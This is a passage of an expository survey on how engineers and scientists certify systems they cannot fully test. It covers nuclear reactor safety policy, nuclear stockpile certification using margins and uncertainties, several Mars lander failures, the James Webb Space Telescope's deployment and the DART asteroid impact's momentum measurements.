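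This defends the practice of risk assessment better than it defends the small probabilities that the assessments produce. The absolute figures have mattered in policy. The Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study to inform Congress about a law on insurance for nuclear accidents, and the study's executive summary compared the risks of reactors and meteorites for the general public. Engineers don't need that comparison to decide which valve to duplicate. Downer's argument has less force against moderate claims. The operating record, without a fault tree, supports the claim that water-cooled reactors melt less often than once in 1,000 years of operation. And where physics removes a whole class of accident, as at EBR-II, the safety claim no longer depends on a complete list of the ways pumps can fail, though it still depends on the conditions of the test.

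Recent American policy gives more weight to that kind of demonstration. NRC rules already required the designer of a novel reactor either to support each safety feature by analysis, tests, experience or a combination of them, with enough data to check the computer codes, or to test a prototype. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also called for a fast route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has already tested and found to work safely. On that route the commission is to review only the risks that arise from the new use, not those the other department has already addressed. The order also told the commission to reconsider the assumption that radiation does harm in proportion to dose, which an experiment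 on Weinberg's 8 billion mice could have tested.

A parallel order set up a Department of Energy test reactor programme, with the aim of having three reactors running by 4 July 2026. More tests of real reactors would be useful evidence, especially if operators take them through failures as the staff at EBR-II did. But a short run of a small reactor, supervised by its designers, does not test the effects of ageing parts, tired operators or local floods. A reviewer with 18 months has to decide how much of the test result applies to the plant that will be built.

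## Nuclear weapons certified without test explosions

The scientists who look after American nuclear weapons know how to run a full test explosion, but government policy prevents them from doing so. The United States exploded more than 1,000 nuclear devices from 1945 onwards, 928 of them in Nevada, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The last test took place on 23 September 1992, according to Wallace, a geophysicist who later directed Los Alamos. President George H. W. Bush announced a moratorium soon afterwards, and President Clinton extended it indefinitely.

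In August 1995 President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of whether U.S. nuclear weapons remained safe and reliable without tests. The directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, have written annual letters since 1996. According to Los Alamos, each director's letter covers the state of the stockpile, whether tests need to resume, whether the scientific tools are adequate, and how ready the country is to test. Independent "red teams" look for mistakes, and Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work. Every year the conclusion has been that no test is needed, but it has never been checked with a nuclear explosion.

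### What replaced the explosions

Under the stockpile stewardship programme, which began in 1993, scientists study parts of the explosion separately. In subcritical experiments, they use explosives to shock plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In hydrodynamic experiments, they study how materials move when driven by explosives. Surveillance teams take some warheads apart each year to look for ageing and defects. Sandia, which is responsible for most of the parts outside the nuclear explosive, can test many of them under realistic conditions.

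At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers compress tiny capsules of fuel until some of the fuel fuses. These experiments have also tested how well simulations predict the results. Simulations had predicted that the capsules would ignite, but a campaign that ended in 2012 did not achieve ignition, and the first success came only in December 2022.

Simulation codes connect all this evidence to a whole weapon. Users run a code on an old test and compare its output with the measurements. Where nobody understands the physics in enough detail, the code has adjustable numbers, which the laboratories call "knobs", and users set them to match the old data. They then run the code on the weapon as it is today, with its aged or replaced parts. The old test supports this second simulation only if the code's error for today's weapon is similar to its error for the tested one, which is a transfer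 premise.

Past nuclear tests provide too little data to establish a weapon's reliability statistically. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005), Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues of JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, point out that few tests examined any one function of any one weapon type. Many tests recorded little beyond totals such as the energy released. Resuming tests would not solve this problem, because even ten successes in ten tests of the same warhead would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

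### Margins and uncertainties

According to the National Academies, the laboratories have organised their evidence since 2001 using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Engineers divide the explosion into steps and assess whether each will go far enough for the next to work. They call each requirement a gate.

Eardley and colleagues explain gates with a petrol engine. Any spark above a threshold strength ignites the fuel, which then releases almost the same energy regardless of the spark's strength. Near the threshold, a slightly weaker spark may not ignite the fuel at all, so the output falls off a "cliff". Engineers therefore want to know how far the spark is from the cliff and how uncertain that distance is.

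Let V be the best estimate of the quantity that matters, at the low end of its expected range, and T the best estimate of the threshold it must exceed. The margin is

M = V − T

The uncertainty is U = U₁ + U₂, where U₁ is how far the true value might lie below V, and U₂ is how far the true threshold might lie above T. The requirement is

M / U > 1

This is the same as V − U₁ > T + U₂, meaning the lowest credible value is above the highest credible threshold. Eardley and colleagues subtract U when they define the margin, so they write the requirement as M > 0.

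Suppose V is 130 and T is 100 in arbitrary units, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 10. The margin is 30. Whether the weapon passes depends on how the analyst calculates U.

| How the analyst calculates U | U | M/U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation each, added | 20 | 1.5 | Pass |
| Two standard deviations each, added | 40 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Two standard deviations each, combined as the root of the sum of squares | 28.3 | 1.06 | Pass |

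Every row describes the same weapon, with about a 1.7% chance that the true value is below the true threshold if the two errors are independent and normally distributed. This kind of inconsistency occurred in the 2007 assessment, when Livermore set U at one standard deviation and Los Alamos at two, according to the National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*. The two laboratories also defined an important threshold differently, and the Academies' committee told them to agree on common definitions.

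The chance of failure also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If V is three standard deviations above a known threshold and the errors are normal, the chance of failure is about 0.13%. If the errors follow a Lorentzian curve, which has much heavier tails, and V is three half-widths above the threshold, the chance is about 10%. Eardley and colleagues compare a heavy tail to the everyday chance that something is "broken". The laboratories have too few data on the nuclear parts of weapons to establish the shape, so they estimate it from simulation and expert judgement.

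The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* shows that a figure of 90% can also mean two different things. Loose manufacturing might make one warhead in ten a dud, or uncertainty about a material property might leave a 10% chance that every warhead is a dud. Using two warheads raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first case but leaves it at 90% in the second. The second case resembles the common-cause failures of reactor safety systems and is the greater worry for a stockpile because many warheads share a design.

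### Criticism of the method

The Academies' committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" but found serious gaps in how the laboratories estimated uncertainty. The laboratories had concentrated on how a code's output changes when its inputs vary. Varying the inputs does not reveal physics that the code leaves out, and such omissions can cause large errors. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, designers overlooked a reaction, and the device released about two and a half times the predicted energy.

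A code's adjustable parameters make its errors harder to trace. The laboratories did not separately measure the errors that come from dividing a weapon into a limited number of computational cells. Such an error could look like a mistake in the physics, and users could hide it by adjusting a parameter. The code would then match the old test for the wrong reason and might fail on a modified weapon. The committee knew of no clear way to estimate a code's accuracy for an experiment nobody had done, and concluded that experts would have to judge whether a new problem was close enough to the old ones.

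The list of gates was also incomplete. A change that increases one margin can reduce another. For example, it may make a warhead more likely to reach full power but less safe in an accident. If nobody has listed the second gate, M/U improves while the weapon gets worse. The committee recommended more experiments to check the codes and wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. According to the summary by the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, it also wanted the laboratories to report M and U for every critical gate in the yearly assessment. Congress's audit office, the GAO, had already complained in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) that the programme lacked clear milestones and formal requirements for technical review.

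Eardley and colleagues proposed measuring the experts' judgement by counting how many of the roughly 1,200 tests had surprised the people who planned them. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they estimated about 24, or 2%. The JASON scientists had not gone through the archive, and suggested that an independent historian do so. They considered a 2% rate acceptable, and thought it probably overstated the rate for the stockpile, because those weapons had been tested more carefully than earlier ones. For comparison, NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000. An estimate based on the failure record of earlier space launches might have been 10%, and the actual rate was between 1% and 2%.

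This is a useful check because it measures how often experts were wrong, including about things their calculations left out. But those experts could learn from the next test, while their successors have had no full nuclear explosion to learn from since 1992.

### Ageing plutonium

One purpose of QMU is to estimate how long the plutonium cores of weapons, called pits, will last. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, although some of the damage repairs itself. A pit's life ends when ageing has removed too much of the weapon's margin, which happens at different ages in different weapon types.

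Older estimates put the minimum lifetime of plutonium pits at roughly 45 to 60 years. Researchers then examined plutonium from pits up to 44 years old and samples artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years, and found no significant change in properties such as density and strength. In 2006 JASON concluded that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gave a lower limit of 85 to 100 years. These figures are lower bounds, not predictions of when the pits will fail.

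JASON sounded more cautious in a short 2019 letter, quoted by Exchange Monitor (2020). The group saw no impending problem but urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible". In FAS's *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*, Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the letter contained no data to support this.

JASON's latest assessment is *Plutonium Aging* (2026). Since 2010, researchers have begun to see some effects of ageing in both naturally and artificially aged samples, but the changes are gradual and do not cast doubt on present performance. The public summary gives no new pit lifetime. The laboratories expect to update margin (M) and uncertainty (U) as a function of pit age for each weapon by fiscal year 2030. JASON warned them about statistical analyses of historical data collected for other purposes, and called for rigorous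 outside review.

The evidence has therefore changed more than the conclusion. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the government is cutting safety corners to fix a problem that leading scientists do not think exists. JASON still wants the capacity to make pits in case ageing causes trouble later, which is a reason to have a factory available but little reason to rush.

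### Moving away from the tested designs

Ageing makes a warhead different from the version that worked in a test, and repairs can too. In 2002 a National Academies committee recommended "change discipline", which meant avoiding changes to the nuclear parts wherever possible. But engineers cannot always copy the original materials easily. When they refurbished the W76 warhead, reproducing a material called Fogbank took substantial effort because production had stopped in the 1990s.

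In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, proposed a different solution, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Cold War designers had accepted small margins to make missile warheads light and compact. A heavier replacement could have larger margins, and the government planned to introduce it without a test. In March 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's design over a more creative one from Los Alamos. According to Hafemeister, only the Livermore design had been through a nuclear test.

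A redesign can increase the uncertainty U as well as the margin M. In the example above, the weapon failed with a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 40. A redesign that doubles the margin to 60 passes only if it adds less than 20 to the uncertainty. Designers can calculate the new margin with their codes, but the added uncertainty depends on how well those codes work outside the range of the old data.

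The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* insisted that any new warhead be "close" to tested ones. Its committee preferred a design between two successful ones to a design beyond them, and wanted changes to move away from known cliffs, where performance drops sharply. It suggested aiming for a ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) of about 3. The laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness and the committee could not supply one, so it recommended trying out possible definitions on past failures and the changes that had fixed them.

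The committee did think certification without a test was possible in principle. It pointed out that the United States used the Hiroshima bomb without first testing that design, and that the designers predicted the first bombs' yields to within a factor of two. But an error that large is far too large for today's requirements. In the example above, half the estimate would be 65, well below the threshold of 100.

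JASON judged that the replacement warhead was not yet ready for certification without a test, according to FAS's *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*. The government never built the warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) describes the dispute over it. Some critics thought that refurbishing old warheads would maintain the stockpile indefinitely and feared that an untested design would create pressure for a test. Others trusted neither refurbishment nor replacement over the long term and wanted to resume testing.

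By 2012 the National Research Council was more open to change. It thought that reusing parts from other tested weapons, or altering nuclear parts within the range of past tests, could be credible. Some proposed safety features would need more scientific understanding first.

### The dispute over resuming tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but he did not make clear what kind of test he meant. AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* connects his wording to American suspicions that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very small nuclear explosions. Some senators thought he might mean tests of missiles and other delivery systems. According to CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright seemed to be describing subcritical experiments, which the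 laboratories were already doing.

The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by 20 November 2026, when *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (Bolt, 2026) reported a new call to do so. On 30 September, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

The officials responsible for the weapons saw no technical need for explosive tests. David Beck, a former Los Alamos manager whom Trump had nominated to run the NNSA's weapons programmes, told senators this three weeks before the announcement, according to Exchange Monitor's *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (2025). Brandon Williams, who became head of the NNSA, had said in April that he would not advise explosive tests. In May 2026 Wright again told senators that the tests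 were unnecessary (Salem, 2026), though he and Williams accepted that the president might order one for other reasons.

Supporters of testing make both technical and political arguments. Senator Tim Sheehy said that the military tests essentially every other system at full scale. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) argues that even very small nuclear explosions help assess reliability and safety, so rivals who secretly conduct them gain an advantage. In August 2026, a State Department official said that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

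Opponents reply that a general return to testing would help rivals more than the United States. Moniz, a former energy secretary, points out that these rivals have less test data and weaker simulation capabilities. According to AIP, Paul Dickman, a retired nuclear policy expert, expected that a return to testing would be expensive, could take years and would need expertise the government has lost.

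A few new tests could check the codes, but they could not establish a failure rate, for the reason Eardley and colleagues gave. If scientists published a detailed prediction in advance and the measurements disagreed, the result would cast doubt on every weapon that relied on the same part of the code. A successful prediction would support the code mainly for designs close to the one tested.

The call for tests that Bolt reported came from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, who wanted them to show how well modern technology would survive a nuclear explosion. The yearly letters about the stockpile do not settle that question, and the Academies' committee had acknowledged that Sandia could not test even warhead components beside a real nuclear blast. Much of today's electronic equipment did not exist in 1992, so the old tests provide less direct evidence about it than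 about the warheads.

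## Spacecraft that get one attempt

Weapons scientists could run a full test if it were allowed, but engineers who land spacecraft on Mars have no way to run one on Earth. Air pressure at the Martian surface is less than 1% of that at sea level on Earth. Air that thin exists on Earth only at heights of 30 kilometres or more. A parachute tested there can open much as it would on Mars, but its load still falls under Earth's gravity.

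Gravity is hard to imitate because it changes an object's weight but not its mass. NASA's Curiosity rover has a mass of about 900 kilograms and weighs 2.6 times as much on Earth as on Mars. Engineers can build a lighter copy that weighs as much on Earth as the rover does on Mars, but at the same speed the copy hits the ground with only 38% of the rover's energy. They can match the weight or the mass but not both, much as designers of model reactors had to choose which ratios to keep.

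When the Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012, it had to slow from about 21,000 kilometres an hour to a standstill in under seven minutes, according to Spaceflight101. A heat shield removed most of the speed while small thrusters steered. A parachute then opened at supersonic speed, the heat shield dropped off, and a radar detected the ground. Next, the descent stage, a frame with eight rocket engines, separated from the parachute with the rover fixed beneath it. Near the surface, in a manoeuvre engineers called the sky crane, the descent stage lowered the rover on cords, set it on its wheels, cut the cords and flew off. A radio signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody could intervene if something went wrong.

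### The evidence for Curiosity's landing

Engineers tested full-size copies of the parachute in a wind tunnel in California, at speeds far below the speed of sound, and tested small models in supersonic tunnels. Most of the evidence that a large parachute of this type opens properly in thin, supersonic air came from balloon-launched flights in 1972 for the Viking landers. The team had to assume that a parachute strong enough in slow air is also strong enough in fast air.

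That assumption failed for two larger parachutes that NASA tested high above the Pacific in 2014 and 2015. Both tore under loads that seemed well below those they had survived in slow tests. So before Perseverance reused Curiosity's landing system in 2021, engineers added a test that Curiosity had not had, firing parachutes into the upper atmosphere on small rockets. In the last of these flights, in 2018, the parachute withstood about 85% more force than engineers expected at Mars.

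The team also relied on designs inherited from earlier missions. In *Mars Science Laboratory entry, descent and landing system verification and validation program*, Mitcheltree, Steltzner and colleagues describe the mission as pushing the limits of technologies qualified by Viking and its successors while adding new ones. The heat shield kept Viking's shape, and the team first planned to keep its material too, which had protected five landers that reached the surface. But Curiosity was heavier and would heat its shield more. Samples of the material failed when engineers exposed them to hot gas at the expected conditions, so the team switched to a different one in 2007.

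To test the last part of the landing, engineers flew the radar on a helicopter and a jet. *Landing System Drop Test* (2011), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how they also built a second rover for testing and practised lowering it from a suspended descent stage. Nobody flew the descent stage on its engines with a rover hanging underneath. Engineers relied on simulation to show that the control system could respond to a swinging rover without making the swing worse. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, simulations had exposed problems in the first version of the sky crane, and engineers then fixed them.

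NASA's Langley Research Center built a simulation of the whole landing. Engineers ran it thousands of times, each time drawing the winds, air density and sensor errors at random from assumed ranges. If 8,000 simulated landings produced no crash, the rule of three would put the crash rate below about one in 2,700. As with the reactor codes, this bound applies only to the simulation. If there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something fatal, the real risk is at least 5%. *MSL Going for a touchdown* (David, 2012) quotes the project manager, Peter Theisinger, making a similar point. He was confident in the work but said the "unknown unknowns" were what would catch the team.

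Curiosity landed successfully, about two and a half kilometres from its target. *Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*, which calls the sky crane "novel and untested", used data recorded during the descent to check the simulation. A single landing gives only one success or failure, but it can supply hundreds of measurements to compare with predictions. Some earlier missions had given up the chance to collect such measurements.

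### Mars Observer

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer on 21 August 1993, three days before it was to enter orbit. The spacecraft was firing explosive valves to pressurise its fuel tanks. Controllers had programmed its transmitter to switch off for ten minutes to protect its amplifier tubes, which nobody had qualified for the shock of the valves firing. The tubes then needed about four minutes to warm up, so controllers expected 14 minutes of silence, but the spacecraft never transmitted again.

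NASA had no data from the time of the failure, so its *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) considered 59 possible failures and eliminated most of them. Its favoured explanation was that oxidiser had seeped through one-way valves during the 11-month cruise and condensed in a cold pipe. When pressurisation began, the oxidiser would have been swept into a line containing fuel, ignited and burst the pipe. The escaping gas would have set the spacecraft spinning.

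To check this idea, the investigators asked JPL to test identical valves. The results implied that one to two grams of oxidiser could have leaked through in 11 months even if the valves were working normally. The investigators calculated that a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line would be a serious concern. However, most experiments that mixed the two liquids produced no pressure surge. The investigators concluded that the leak was the most probable cause, but called this "supported (but not proven)".

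The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, and AIP reports that the valves were meant to work for only those five days. In February 1992 managers postponed the step until the spacecraft reached Mars, because early pressurisation had caused problems on other missions. The change avoided a known risk, but the valves then had to hold back oxidiser for 11 months in the cold. NASA's investigators criticised the project for relying too much on designs inherited from Earth-orbiting satellites. JPL could easily have obtained the missing evidence by running its valve test before the launch.

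### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999. Its makers had about half the budget of Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, and to save money they left out any means of sending data during the descent. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) nevertheless identified a probable cause from the design and the test records.

Each leg had a sensor to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the engines. When the legs sprang open, while the lander was still on its parachute, the jolt could produce a false touchdown signal. The software was supposed to ignore any signal from before the final 40 metres, but it stored the false one and acted on it as soon as the lander reached that height. The lander was then falling at 13 metres per second. With the engines off, it would have hit the ground at

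√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

instead of the planned 2.4.

Engineers had tested the legs, and the false signals appeared in the results. They had also tested the touchdown software, but without the lander in its flight configuration, so the error did not show up. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed this failure as a possibility, but the contractor's incorrect description of how the software worked reassured them.

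The board also listed the functions that a prudent team would have checked for the landing, and how this team had checked each one. It assessed the tests of 27 functions and judged 22 of them adequate. The touchdown software's test was among the five it judged inadequate. For the 13 functions that engineers had checked by analysis alone, it judged only 5 of the analyses adequate. The board urged JPL to return to its rule of "test as you fly, and fly as you test". Villar, Giovingo and colleagues (2018), in *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation*, acknowledge that a Mars landing team cannot follow this rule completely.

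The lander sent no data, so the board could not rule out six other explanations. The board accepted that leaving out the transmitter made sense for the project, which had to spend its money on landing safely, but not for NASA, which had more landers to build.

### Schiaparelli

Europe's Schiaparelli lander did transmit during its descent on 19 October 2016, so investigators could reconstruct its crash almost second by second. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, reports that the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor set a warning flag, and while the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning at the sensor's maximum rate. As a result, its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down.

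To find its height, the software multiplied the distance measured by the radar by the cosine of the angle from vertical. For a distance of 3.7 kilometres, this gives

3.7 × cos 165° ≈ −3.6 kilometres

which would put the lander far below the ground. The software therefore released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds and shut them off. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

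The designers had believed the flag would stay up for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed up for about a second. At the same rate of turn, 15 milliseconds would have caused an error of only two or three degrees, and the landing would probably have succeeded. Nobody had measured this duration when the sensor was delivered, or tested how the sensor behaved beyond its limit, because the simulations predicted that the swinging would stay within its range.

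Those simulations were the only check of the whole landing, and their parachute model left out the way a canopy pulses in and out at supersonic speed. NASA knew how to model this motion, and when it ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, many of the simulated landings exceeded the sensor's limit. The project had also cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but Tolker-Nielsen's board concluded that the test would not have helped. It would have been subsonic, and the violent motion appears only well above the speed of sound.

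The software could have handled errors better, even with a wrong parachute model. A check that the height was not negative would have caught the error, and the board thought the lander might then have reached the ground safely using its radar. Engineers can add such a check without knowing which part will fail.

### Viking 1

Viking Lander 1 touched down in July 1976 and worked for more than six years. By the end, one of its two radio receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to an antenna that had to point at Earth, and a program stored on the lander kept it pointed. Mudgway (1983) explains in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that controllers could then send commands or receive data only if that program worked.

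The lander's batteries were also wearing out, so in 1982 controllers sent new instructions for charging them. Contact ended in November after one of these transmissions. The usual explanation, repeated by the amateur satellite organisation AMSAT, is that the new instructions overwrote the data for pointing the antenna. Two official accounts, Mudgway's and JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), give no cause.

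If the explanation is right, controllers could have fixed the small mistake with one more transmission, but the mistake had cut off the spacecraft's only way to receive one. After the first receiver failed, routine maintenance had to be right the first time. NASA made a similar mistake in 2006, when an update to the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor put antenna data in the wrong place in its memory. According to Scientific American, the error led months later to an overheated battery and the loss of the spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, uses the losses of Viking 1 and Mars Observer as analogies for building superintelligence.

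### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb was too large to fit unfolded in its rocket, and it was going about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, meaning items whose failure could by itself ruin the mission. Most were involved in unfolding the telescope. If each had failed independently once in 1,000 times, the chance that all would work was

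0.999³⁴⁴ ≈ 71%

A 95% chance would have required each to fail no more than about once in 6,700 times.

Webb launched on 25 December 2021 and had unfolded completely by 8 January 2022. This success is weak evidence that the 344 parts that had to work were reliable. If all 344 were alike, the rule of three would imply only that each fails less than about once in 115 times, and at that rate a second Webb would have a 5% chance of unfolding. Engineers had stronger evidence from unfolding the actual telescope on the ground, with equipment to support its weight. Testing in 2018 also shook fasteners loose from the sunshield cover, and engineers fixed them before launch.

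The controllers also sent commands for most of the steps one by one and could stop between them, which a Mars lander cannot do during its descent. Before tightening the sunshield, they paused for a day or two to cool some motors and adjust the power supply.

### The record of Mars landings

The table covers spacecraft that reached Mars and were meant to land gently. It leaves out two small probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander and were designed to hit the ground at high speed.

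| Agency | Years of arrival | Attempts | Worked on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1971–1974 | 4 | 0 |
| NASA | 1976 | 2 | 2 |
| NASA | 1997–1999 | 2 | 1 |
| NASA | 2004–2021 | 6 | 6 |
| European agencies | 2003–2016 | 2 | 0 |
| China | 2021 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the failures nearly succeeded. The Soviet Mars 3 landed in 1971 but stopped transmitting within about two minutes. Britain's Beagle 2 went missing in 2003, and images published in 2015 showed it on the Martian surface with some of its solar panels still folded.

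NASA's six successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 39%. An observer who initially considered all failure rates equally likely would put the chance of failure next time at one in eight. Both figures treat the six landings as repeats of one trial, but the landings used three methods, twice each. Spirit and Opportunity landed in airbags, as Pathfinder had. Phoenix and InSight landed on legs, using a design closely related to Mars Polar Lander's, after engineers had corrected the faults that the investigation and later tests exposed. The other two landings used the sky crane, which was the only new method.

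NASA has tried four new methods of landing on Mars, with Viking, Pathfinder, Mars Polar Lander and Curiosity, and three of them worked the first time. That is compatible with a true success rate between 19% and 99%. The record gives good reason to expect another lander of Perseverance's design to land safely, but much less reason to expect a different kind of lander to do so, even if the same engineers build it.

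Landers carrying astronauts to Mars would probably weigh 20 tonnes or more, too heavy for current parachutes, so they would have to slow down by firing their engines forwards while still moving faster than sound. SpaceX's Falcon 9 boosters already do this on their way back to Earth, at heights where the air is about as thin as it is on Mars. NASA has studied those flights as a partial test of the method, though a booster has no crew cabin and moves much more slowly than a spacecraft arriving from another planet.

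## Asteroid deflection before and after the DART impact

Engineers can rehearse the deflection of a dangerous asteroid on a harmless one, whereas they cannot rehearse a Mars landing on Earth. NASA did this on 26 September 2022, when its DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Scientists had published predictions beforehand, so the impact tested their methods as well as the spacecraft.

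Using a pair of asteroids made the result easy to measure. A change in speed of a few millimetres a second barely shows in an asteroid's path round the Sun for years, but it can make a small moon finish each orbit noticeably earlier. Astronomers can time the orbits from Earth, because the pair dims whenever one body passes in front of the other or into its shadow. The trial also needed a safety argument, and *Predictions for the Dynamical States of the Didymos System* (2022) cites a calculation that the impact would change the pair's path round the Sun only slightly and could not put it on course for Earth.

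### The beta factor

When a spacecraft hits an asteroid, it transfers all its momentum (mass times speed) to the asteroid. The impact also throws rock back the way the spacecraft came, and the recoil gives the asteroid an additional push. Beta (β) is the total momentum the asteroid gains divided by the spacecraft's momentum. It is 1 if the debris adds nothing and 2 if the debris adds as much as the spacecraft did.

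For a spacecraft of mass m and speed U that hits an asteroid of mass M head-on, the change in the asteroid's speed is

Δv = β × m × U / M

DART had a mass of 579.4 kilograms and hit at 6,145 metres per second, so its momentum was about 3.56 million kg m/s. Scientists at first put the mass of Dimorphos at about 4.3 billion kilograms. With β = 1, the change in speed would be

3.56 million / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.00083 m/s

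or 0.83 millimetres per second. Dimorphos was circling Didymos at about 177 millimetres per second, once every 11 hours and 55 minutes. DART hit it from the front and slowed it down, which dropped it into a smaller orbit with a shorter period. For small changes, the period falls by about three times the fraction of speed lost. The spacecraft's momentum alone would therefore take about 10 minutes off each orbit.

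### Predictions before the impact

DART's modelling group simulated the impact with several computer codes. Stickle, DeCoster and colleagues (2022) summarise the work in *Effects of impact and target parameters on the results* and predict a β between 1 and 5. The range was wide because nobody knew what Dimorphos was made of. If it was a loose pile with a strength of about 10 pascals, roughly the pressure under a millimetre of water, β could be about 5. Material as strong as weak rock gave a β of about 2, and a single solid boulder could give as little as 1.

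Laboratory impacts suggested a higher minimum. Experimenters had fired a three-centimetre aluminium ball at 5.4 kilometres per second into small rocks held together with concrete, and measured a β of 3.4. In solid targets, β also rose with the size of the projectile. The group extrapolated from such experiments to a half-tonne spacecraft and estimated a β of at least 3, but called this estimate speculative.

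The modellers had tested their codes on laboratory impacts too. In one blind comparison, two codes predicted the crater size and the extent of fracturing to within 10–40%. But an impact could give very different asteroids the same push. A strong, solid surface and a weak surface that was half empty space both gave a β of about 2.7, though the crater was 6.5 metres across in the first and 20.5 metres across in the second. A correct prediction of β would therefore not show that the modellers had the asteroid's properties right.

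NASA formally required the impact to change the orbital period by at least 73 seconds, which was much less than these predictions and about an eighth of what the spacecraft's momentum alone should achieve. Meeting the requirement would show that DART had hit its target and that telescopes could detect the effect, but it would reveal almost nothing about the debris.

### The measured push and the missing mass

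Dimorphos's orbital period fell by 33 minutes, plus or minus one minute. Astronomy Now's *NASA's spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA's Hera reveals* (2026) calls the deflection larger than models predicted. It was much larger than the minimum but well inside the published range, since a β of 1 to 5 corresponds to a change of roughly 10 to 50 minutes. That range ruled out little, because debris flying backwards cannot bring β below 1.

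Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that Dimorphos had slowed by 2.70 millimetres per second. For a mass of 4.3 billion kilograms, the simple relation gives a β of about 3.3. Their full analysis, which allowed for the directions of the spacecraft and the debris and for uncertainty in the asteroid's shape, gave 3.6 for a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre. But nobody had measured the density, and β ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 across the densities they considered possible.

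Later work has lowered the estimate of β. By 2026 astronomers had detected the tiny change in the pair's path around the Sun. *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (Kurosawa and Takada, 2026) reports that another team used this change to derive a mass for Dimorphos of only 2.7 ± 0.4 billion kilograms. With this mass, the simple relation gives a β of about 2.

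*DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar figure without assuming a mass. The team adjusted a model of the flying debris until it reproduced pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope and a small Italian spacecraft that followed DART. Adding up the momentum of the modelled debris gave a β of 2.13 ± 0.19. The earlier result was already public, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a blind prediction would be.

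The lower mass depends on how much of the debris escaped from both asteroids, because only that part affects the pair's path round the Sun. Call κ the share of the debris's momentum that got away from the pair. The team behind the lower mass assumed that κ was between 0.9 and 1, and Song and colleagues calculate 0.92. Kurosawa and Takada's model allows it to be as low as 0.6. If β for the pair as a whole is 2.0, then β for Dimorphos is

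1 + (2.0 − 1) / κ

which is about 2.1 for κ = 0.92 but 2.7 for κ = 0.6. The higher value would put the mass at about 3.5 billion kilograms. The European Space Agency (ESA) sent its Hera spacecraft to settle the matter, and Raducan, Jutzi and colleagues (2024), in *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact*, expected it to measure the mass in early 2027.

### What Hera found

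Before Hera arrived, scientists disagreed about what the impact had done to Dimorphos. Raducan and colleagues looked for simulated asteroids on which an impact would produce the observed push and debris. The best match was a rubble pile with a strength of less than a few pascals. In every case they simulated, the impact deformed the whole body and left no conventional crater. ESA told the public in *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024) that Hera might find no crater.

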